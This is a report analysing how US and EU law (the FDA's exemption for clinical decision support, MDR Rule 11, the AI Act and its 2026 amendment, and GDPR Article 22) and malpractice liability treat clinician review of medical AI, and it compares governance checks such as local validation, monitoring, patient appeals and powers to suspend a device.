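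The statute's test is whether the developer intends the software to let doctors check its advice, and it does not require evidence that they do. The FDA says that some developers may need usability tests, but such tests are more likely to show whether doctors can understand the information than whether they read it when busy. In its guidance, the FDA also notes that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its practical conclusions about this bias mainly concern software for urgent decisions, although clinicians in the experiments also followed wrong advice when they were not under time pressure.

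There are still good reasons for the exemption. Without it, the FDA would have to regulate many reminders, order forms and guideline tools that do little more than a textbook. The fourth criterion also encourages developers to disclose their inputs and studies, because doing so can spare them regulation. Lunde found almost no evaluations of patient outcomes for cleared devices, so FDA review often provides less evidence than a clinician might assume.

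The exemption is easiest to defend when software matches a patient's record to a published guideline, because a doctor can find an error by reading the guideline. It is harder to defend for a program that ranks cancer drugs from a database of studies. The oncologist may have every report, but to check the ranking she would have to repeat much of the analysis, and few oncologists will do that between appointments.

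### Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation

In the EU, software with a medical purpose is a device even if a clinician can check it. The difference from US law is clearest for drug-interaction alerts, which the FDA lists among its examples of exempt software. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

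The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes by risk. Rule 11 sets the class of most software.

| Use of the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The decisions may cause a serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The decisions may cause death or an irreversible deterioration of health | III |
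| Monitors physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| All other software | I |

Manufacturers of class I software generally declare its compliance themselves. For class IIa and above, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put a large share of medical software in class III, because many wrong decisions can lead to death. EU guidance therefore combines the rule with the IMDRF scale. Under that guidance, a stroke alert that drives care in a critical condition belongs in class IIb, and software that diagnoses the stroke in class III. The long-term cardiovascular score would probably fall into class IIa and so need an outside assessment in Europe, although the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against it.

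Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that a decision could do, not by how much the software contributes to the decision. The class therefore stays the same whether a doctor reviews each output or is tired and accepts them all. This makes the rule harder to evade than the US exemption, but also less precise. A program that adds one minor fact to a decision about brain surgery can be in the same class as one that in practice makes a less dangerous decision by itself.

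Manufacturers can still influence the result, because the rule applies to software "intended to provide information" for medical decisions. Under the MDR, the intended purpose comes from the manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. If a program summarises patients' records, the company might describe it as an administrative aid. If the authorities accept this description, the program may not count as a device, even though a doctor who reads only the summary will base her decision on it.

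### High-risk systems and the Article 6(3) exemption

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The MDR is one of these laws, and it requires such an assessment for software in class IIa or above, so AI software in those classes is high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing regards this as settled since a political agreement in May 2026.

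Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. For these uses only, Article 6(3) contains an exemption based on influence. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

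- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

This exemption hardly reaches medical devices, although it looks like a test for telling support from decision. A stroke alert in class IIb is high-risk under Article 6(1), whether or not it influences doctors' decisions. The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate matters such as their health. Software that ranks emergency patients by their symptoms and history would almost certainly do that. A program that only converts triage notes into standard codes might qualify for the exemption.

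The provider, usually the developer, makes this assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, still requires providers to document the assessment and register the system, but with less information than before. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

The amendment also changes the rules for AI built into larger products, such as noise reduction inside a CT scanner. Such AI is a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or performance optimisation, for example, is not. However, the new Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer that describes noise reduction as performance optimisation should therefore not benefit from the exclusion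 if a failure could hide a brain bleed.

### Oversight duties for manufacturers and hospitals

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

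Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health or safety.

Together the two articles cover three of the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier (knowledge, authority and the practical ability to intervene), but neither mentions the fourth, time. "Necessary support" could include enough time to check an output, but Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could train its radiologists and give them full authority to override the software, yet leave them only ten seconds per scan, and an inspector who checked only training records and job descriptions would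 find nothing wrong.

The requirement to stay aware of automation bias also offers modest protection, since physicians with AI training still followed planted errors. The 2026 amendment weakened a separate, general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support this understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

It is unclear how Article 14 will apply to a device that clears cases nobody reads. Under a lenient reading, the device for prostate scans could comply if staff can send any case to a radiologist and somebody audits the cleared ones. Under a stricter reading, it might not comply, because overseers must be able to reject the output "in any particular situation" and a radiologist can't do that for a scan she never receives. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit a system's autonomy, which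 gives some support to the lenient reading but could equally justify stronger safeguards for more autonomous systems. For image reconstruction, the requirement that overseers be able to reverse an output arguably means that the hospital must be able to recover the original image where one existed.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but the amendment to the AI Act postponed this by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

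| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product laws give equivalent protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
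| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI under product laws, including medical devices |

Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that the August 2028 date covers most AI-enabled devices. Emergency triage software that is also a device could belong to both groups. The amendment requires the software's provider to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but does not make clear which of the two dates applies.

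Devices already on the market get a further concession. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply to that model only after its design changes significantly. The concession covers later units of the same model and extends to operators, including hospitals that use the device. A company therefore has a reason to launch before August 2028 and to avoid major improvements afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

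The EU nearly removed medical devices from most of the AI Act. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections, and the high-risk duties apply directly only to products under Section A. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to Section B. Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament voted for such a move by a large majority on 26 March 2026. But the final agreement of 7 May kept devices in Section A and moved only machinery, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

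Manufacturers were disappointed. MedTech Europe, their industry association, writes in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had wanted a single route to compliance through the device regulations. That would avoid duplicate paperwork, and a notified body already assessing a device could check its AI at the same time. But Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply directly, and device law has no general duty of human oversight to replace them. It does have a narrower duty, which requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error.

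Under the amended Act, the Commission can still limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for devices, but only where product law gives at least equivalent protection. This range includes Article 14, which requires manufacturers to design for human oversight, but not Article 26, which requires hospitals to provide overseers. The manufacturer's duty could therefore shrink while the hospital's remained. However, device law contains so little on human oversight that the Commission would have difficulty justifying a large cut to Article 14.

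The question may also return in a separate reform of device law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would amend the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, with some changes. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warns that the member states' position would lower safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from testing, so it is not neutral, but its warning suggests that the treatment of AI in devices is still under negotiation. Rule 11 and the August 2028 date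 remain unchanged until a reform becomes law.

### The SCHUFA judgment and medical scores

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals that use AI on patients' data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A judgment about credit scores has made it less certain that a physician's signature is always enough to take a decision outside this rule.

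SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the score to banks. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

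The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against the agency that had calculated the score, and the bank might be unable to explain the score. Patients can face a similar gap when a hospital relies on a score that its own staff do not understand. But the Court has not ruled on a medical device, and its reasoning about credit scores does not automatically apply to medicine.

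The credit agency and the bank in that case were separate organisations, whereas a hospital usually both runs the software and treats the patient, so it is responsible for both steps and the patient knows whom to ask. The judgment fits better when an outside company scores patients under its own responsibility and a hospital or insurer acts on the result. Within a single hospital, a patient would more likely argue that the doctor's approval was an empty formality. European data protection authorities already hold that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

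The strength of the influence also matters. In the invented stroke example, the alert had an influence of 0.8 on the night shift and 0.2 at the clinic. The night shift's figure is fairly close to the banks' behaviour, so the same software could produce an automated decision there and ordinary advice at the clinic. The Court set no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether an alert with an influence of 0.5 would count as an automated decision.

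The effect on the person must also be significant. The data protection authorities cite effects on access to health services as an example, so closing a cancer investigation or withholding a transfer would probably qualify. Noise reduction would not, since it does not evaluate the patient. When software ends an investigation with no human review, Article 22 may apply even without the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment matters more for scores that staff almost always follow, such as those used to choose who gets a specialist appointment.

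Applying Article 22 widely in medicine would be awkward, because it allows decisions based on health data only with suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious stroke patient can't consent, and a hospital could hardly switch off a useful alert for that reason. Courts may therefore hesitate to treat a clinical alert as a decision unless legislators provide a legal basis. This objection is much weaker for scores that control access to non-urgent care, because the hospital has time to ask for consent and the patient has time to challenge the result.

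### Declared purpose or foreseeable influence

These laws give a clinician's review very different weight.

| Rule | What it examines | Effect of a clinician's review |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Type of data, form of the output, and whether a professional can review its basis | The possibility of review can take software out of device regulation |
| Rule 11 | The harm that a decision could do | None |
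| AI Act, Article 6(1) | Whether product law requires an outside assessment | None |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether a listed system materially influences decisions | Can help exempt a listed use, but not a device that is high-risk under Article 6(1) |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a decision rests solely on automated processing | Counts only if the review is meaningful |

The best argument for classifying devices by declared purpose is that the purpose is known before anyone uses the product, which gives regulators a fixed claim to test. It also lets hospitals see which uses the manufacturer has tested. A device's actual influence on decisions depends on staffing, experience and the time of day, which the manufacturer doesn't control. If classification depended on influence, the stroke alert might need a new approval because one hospital had lost its night radiologist. A good device could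 also move into a stricter class because doctors had correctly learned to trust it.

Declared purpose also helps to divide responsibility, because it makes it easier to tell who has departed from it. If a hospital ignores the manufacturer's instructions and uses a triage tool to rule out strokes, the manufacturer can point to those instructions. The AI Act goes further and treats an organisation as the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

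The argument for judging devices by their foreseeable influence is that the same device, under the same label, can cause very different harm in a clinic than on a night shift. Manufacturers can also state a modest purpose for a product that they expect doctors to use more ambitiously. The FDA's 2022 letter about stroke software shows that regulators may discover such use only after the product is on the market. A test based on foreseeable use would require manufacturers to plan for tired doctors as well as ideal ones.

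Such a test can be precise enough for law. Article 14 already covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 6(1b) is based on the consequences of failure rather than the manufacturer's description. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems intended to create intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

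Manufacturers could also estimate influence before sale with a fairly small experiment. Suppose doctors under realistic time pressure see 50 cases with a positive output and 50 comparable cases with a negative one. If they order a transfer after 90 percent of positive outputs and 10 percent of negative ones, the estimated influence is 0.8, with a margin of error of about 0.12. If the rates are 55 and 35 percent, it is 0.2, with a margin of about 0.19. The experiment could distinguish the night shift from the clinic, but not an influence of 0.4 from one of 0.5. The margins assume independent decisions, so they would be wider if a few doctors each read many cases. A simulated night shift may also differ from a real one.

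Regulators could keep classifying devices by declared purpose but decide how much evidence to require within each class by a device's foreseeable influence on clinical decisions. The manufacturer of a stroke alert would then have to test it with doctors working under night-shift conditions, including on cases where the software misses the clot. If the doctors rarely caught those misses, the regulator could require a lower error rate or restrict the device to hospitals where a radiologist reads every scan within a set time. The FDA already does something similar when it refuses to exempt the 24-hour heart score, because it considers how much time a doctor will have to check the recommendation.

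## Who answers for errors and where else checks can be placed

A patient harmed by a device may sue, regardless of how regulators classify it, and the doctor who signed the decision is an obvious person to blame. The prospect of a lawsuit can also change how the doctor uses the device.

### A cyst that the software calls suspicious

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid gland with ultrasound. She judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may get a biopsy and further treatment that he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, his treatment will start late and she may be liable for the delay.

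The safest choice for the doctor may not be the best one for her patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients are in this position, 3 of them have cancer, and a missed cancer does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. Doing a biopsy on everyone causes 97 units of harm and doing none causes 57, so the patients as a group do better if she trusts her own reading. But an unnecessary biopsy does the doctor little harm, while missing a cancer that software had flagged could get her sued. If a miss is 99 times worse for her than an unnecessary biopsy, the formula for the best operating threshold gives her a cut-off of 1 percent risk. The patients' risk is 3 percent, so she will practice defensive medicine and order all 100 biopsies.

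Accepting the flag carries some legal risk too. If the biopsy is inconclusive and a surgeon then damages a nerve while removing part of the gland, the patient may ask why his doctor abandoned a correct reading.

### How negligence law treats the two choices

A patient would usually claim that the doctor was negligent, and if so, the doctor's employer may have to pay. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* adds that healthcare organisations may share liability if they deploy untested tools or train staff badly, and that developers can be liable for a flawed system.

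Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains the English rules on negligence. A doctor who was wrong is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did (*Bolam*, 1957) and that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997). A court would therefore ask whether responsible endocrinologists might have taken the nodule for a cyst and left it alone. The patient couldn't win just by showing that the tool is more accurate than the average doctor, because this doctor may be better than average. He would also have to prove that the delay probably made his illness worse, which may be difficult with a slow-growing cancer.

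Berz proposes that doctors should have a duty to follow an AI tool's advice only if the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. Even then, she may depart from the advice for a clinical reason, such as clear signs on the ultrasound that the nodule contains only fluid, but not merely because she feels uneasy.

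Following an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable, but it could still be negligent if the output contradicts other clinical signs and the doctor makes no further checks. The endocrinologist would be in a better position if she repeated the scan or asked a colleague before sending the patient for surgery. One weakness of the proposal is that opaque risk scores would rarely meet the third condition, so doctors would rarely have a duty to follow them, even where doing so would clearly help patients.

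Berz notes that courts may also draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. In one case, an employer had not carried out compulsory noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. A doctor who overrides a device is probably safer if she records what it reported and why she disagreed. But one of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected AI advice could affect their liability. If many doctors feel the same, hospitals that count overrides will get incomplete data.

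### How jurors and medical experts judge the doctor

Most US malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them, so researchers have turned to hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told US adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, her physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

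| AI advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care, although he had departed from normal care as well as from the AI. In the United States, the penalty for rejecting such advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, a physician who rejected it and gave standard care got little or no credit.

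It is hard to say which row fits the endocrinologist. If the nodule was plainly a cyst, leaving it alone was standard care and the AI's advice was unusual, so rejecting it should expose her to little liability. But once the patient turns out to have cancer, jurors may regard the biopsy as standard care, which would put her in the worst row.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a different experiment, which varied what participants learned about the AI. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it. Participants were more lenient if they knew the AI's error rates. Where both had missed the bleed, this information lowered the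 share siding with the patient from a half to a third. The endocrinologist's lawyer would therefore want jurors to hear that 97 of 100 such flags were false.

The order of work also affected how mock jurors judged a radiologist's error. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 participants, in which the radiologist missed the bleed in both scenarios. Nearly 75 percent found that she had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53 percent did if she had also read it beforehand. A hospital might therefore adopt the extra reading for legal protection, although the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak.

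These participants read short summaries and heard no opposing experts, so the percentages don't predict verdicts, but they suggest that doctors have reason to fear contradicting a device. Higher liability might not make doctors more cautious about AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which physicians may underuse AI at intermediate levels of liability and overuse it at high levels, where the AI's developer has invested more in accuracy.

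### Whether the clinician should carry the responsibility

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who already have little time or attention to spare. This is hard to dispute where oversight is impossible, since a radiologist can't catch a cancer on a scan she never receives. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that clinicians also can't inspect training data, change an update or detect a gradual decline in performance by themselves. It would make developers responsible for documenting limitations and validating updates, hospitals for testing and monitoring, and clinicians for applying the output to their patient.

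Liability is supposed to encourage whoever can prevent an error to do so. If a doctor can't prevent it, the threat of a lawsuit only encourages her to avoid the device or order more tests. The developer could correct a fault in the device in every hospital at once, but has less reason to do so if doctors pay the damages.

There are also good reasons to keep a named clinician responsible. A patient needs somebody who knows his case, can explain the decision and has the power to change it. Berz argues that AI does not relieve a doctor of the duty to justify her decisions in terms others can understand. Some clinicians in the focus groups of *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* doubted that human decisions are more transparent than AI decisions, but the paper concludes that a clinician, unlike an AI output, is accountable. Making one person responsible also protects patients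 from having the developer, the hospital and the firm that adapted the software all blame one another.

These reasons support requiring a clinician to explain and correct decisions, but not making her pay for faults she couldn't have found. She could remain liable for errors that a careful doctor in her position would have caught, while the hospital compensates patients for the rest and recovers the money from the developer where it can. For errors that nobody can trace to one party, Berz suggests considering proportionate liability or no-fault compensation, within defined areas.

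### Price's three levels of governance

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, divides the governance of medical AI into three levels in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025). Central bodies such as the FDA check whether a device works at all, hospitals check whether it works in their own setting, and the clinician checks whether it works for the patient being treated.

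Price thinks the current system leaves too much to the clinician. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate AI, and that automation bias will persist even as medical schools teach the subject. He also told University of Michigan Law School that a suitable clinician is often unavailable. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work could help people who have no ophthalmologist nearby, but not if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

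In the near term, Price wants hospitals to define the clinician's task, because explaining a result kindly is a different job from verifying it. In the long term, he wants regulators to test devices with minimal clinician oversight and experts to audit random samples of their output. The long-term plan suits a retinal test in a remote clinic better than the thyroid tool, whose user has the patient and the ultrasound image in front of her. Central review and hospital testing are both patchy, so removing the clinician's check before those improve would leave patients with less protection.

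### Harms that no single reviewer can detect

Even a skilled clinician cannot detect some errors from a single case. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss "intersectional" harms, which affect people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. *SherlockMS and the Case of the Blind Watchdog*, a commentary on the viewpoint, describes a US algorithm that was trained on cost data and systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A doctor checking one patient's score would have found it plausible.

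Suppose a tool misses 10 percent of cancers in most patients but 30 percent in older Black women, who account for 2 percent of cancers. A doctor who sees 50 cancers a year will see about one in this group, and the tool will miss one about every three years, which is too few to reveal a pattern. A hospital network with 5,000 cancers would have 100 in this group, and would find 30 misses where it expected 10. But it would notice the difference only if it recorded age, sex and ethnicity and analysed them together. Manufacturers often provide little data for comparison. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites an analysis of 903 FDA-authorised devices in which fewer than a third reported performance by sex and fewer than a quarter by age.

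CORE-MD, an EU-funded project on evidence for high-risk medical devices, reached a related conclusion about approval, that planning to have a human verify an AI tool's output is not currently enough to make the tool low-risk. Its proposed risk score for AI software, which runs from 4 to 12 points and has no official status, gives manufacturers no credit for such plans because the user's expertise is unknown. It does give a better score to tools whose output a clinician can easily check, such as an outline drawn over the original scan. Giving credit for ease of checking but not for plans to check seems right, though a doctor may still fail to check an outline that is easy to check.

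### Testing the clinician and the device together

One alternative is to test how clinicians perform with the device before it is approved, as well as how the device performs alone. This can show whether doctors follow its wrong answers, reject its right ones or misunderstand its display. Price cites an analysis of problems reported to the FDA. Most were technical, but those involving human use or workflow, which a test of the software alone would miss, were four times as likely to harm patients.

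It is feasible to test clinicians and AI together. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested 38 physicians in a physical simulation, and the Shared CAIRE project assessed several kinds of decision support with clinicians in context, including tools that talk to patients before a clinician approves or vetoes the result. The experiments on wrong suggestions described earlier are also joint tests, and they are fairly good evidence that the method exposes failures in clinicians' review.

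Such tests need many cases when errors are rare. If a device is wrong in 2 percent of cases, researchers need 2,500 cases to observe how doctors respond to 50 errors. They can add errors deliberately, but AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that vigilance can fall when AI rarely errs, so doctors in the test may be more alert than in ordinary use. The results also depend on who takes part. *The human variable* (2026) notes that the accuracy of thyroid ultrasound varies greatly with the operator's experience and scanning technique, so a trial with specialists may not predict results in a general clinic.

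### Local validation

A hospital can also test a device on its own patients before using it, which catches errors caused by a different scanner or mix of patients. The Regulatory Review describes Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A radiologist elsewhere might have taken months to notice the failure, but comparing the algorithm's results with a few hundred confirmed diagnoses could have revealed it before any patient depended on them.

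Small hospitals have too few cases to test a device precisely. A hospital with 50 confirmed bleeds can measure a sensitivity of 90 percent only to within about 8 percentage points. Five similar hospitals that pool their cases can measure it to within about 4, though pooling may hide a fault at one of them. Local validation also can't reveal errors that begin after an update.

Cost is the other obstacle. The Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) reports that recommendations from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI leave most of the burden to individual facilities. The hospitals that most need a device because they lack specialists may be the least able to test it. Price's *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* therefore calls for public policy to help hospitals build the capacity to test devices.

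### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring catches errors that appear or grow after a device enters use. When the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital in 2020, systems that predicted sepsis became much less accurate, although the software had not changed. A hospital can detect such a decline by comparing predictions with later diagnoses. Individual doctors are less likely to notice it because each sees only a few more odd results than usual.

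The main US reporting system is much more limited. It is an FDA database that collects reports of individual malfunctions, injuries and deaths. According to the research that Price reviews, five devices accounted for 98 percent of the reports on AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and most reports described the error only as a "malfunction". Almost a third of reports on all devices arrived late. Clinicians and patients don't have to report anything. A cancer that a device missed may never appear in the database, because the doctor who finds it a year later may not know that software had cleared the scan.

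Price points out that insurers rarely pay hospitals for continuous monitoring of a device's performance. Such monitoring also works poorly when no later event shows which answer was right, as when a device ranks cancer treatments. But it has no good substitute as a way to detect drift in a diagnostic device.

### Human review when a patient appeals

Patients sometimes know that a result is wrong before anyone else does. Suppose a device clears 6,000 skin lesions, 3 of which are cancers, and 60 patients ask for a human review because their lesion keeps changing. If one of the three patients with cancer is among them, the 60 reviews find a cancer. A random sample of 60 cleared lesions would have only about a 3 percent chance of including one.

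Appeals work much less well in screening, because most patients have no symptoms and so no reason to doubt a normal result. They also depend on patients knowing that software made the assessment and feeling confident enough to challenge it. People who distrust hospitals or speak the language poorly may be the least likely to appeal, so this check could miss the same groups that Abulibdeh and colleagues worry about.

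Appeals are better suited to refusals of care, because the patient knows about the decision and has a reason to contest it. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) examined 31 US case studies, including some in which insurers used AI tools to deny care that physicians considered necessary. There is little evidence on how well appeals correct clinical errors. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, only 11 of 140 papers proposed ways to contest or override AI, compared with 24 that proposed explanations. A hospital that offers appeals should at least have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the device's answer, because seeing it first may lead the reviewer to repeat it.

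### The power to suspend a device

Suspending a device limits how many patients an error affects, but only after another check has found the error. Suppose a scanner upgrade cuts a device's sensitivity from 97 to 90 percent in a hospital network that examines 100 patients with cancer each month. The device then misses seven more cancers a month, and it might miss about 20 more before a committee that meets every three months acts. Someone who can switch the device off the same day could prevent most of those misses.

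Suspending a device by mistake also makes patients wait longer while staff do the work by hand. It therefore makes sense to require little evidence for a pause of a few days and much more for a permanent ban. Research cited by Price shows the need for a power to suspend devices, since 43.4 percent of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance. But recalls don't show whether hospitals would act sooner by themselves. Duke Health describes a framework that applies the conditions for effective oversight from procurement to decommissioning, so before buying a device, a hospital would have to consider how to stop using it.

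Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to own governance and have the authority to suspend harmful systems. A department that has cut posts because of a device has a reason to keep it running, so it helps if someone outside the department can suspend it. A community board might also take a harm to 2 percent of patients more seriously than a hospital that looks at the average. But it might stop a useful device after one shocking case, and it would depend on the hospital for data. Both problems would be smaller if the board had a right to see results for each group of patients and the hospital's safety officer could order a short pause.

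Whoever holds this power needs clinicians to report the tool's errors. When the endocrinologist overrides a false flag, she protects one patient, but the tool will flag the next cyst in the same way. If ten endocrinologists each report eight such cases a month, the safety officer has 80 cases and can check whether the tool regularly flags cysts by mistake.
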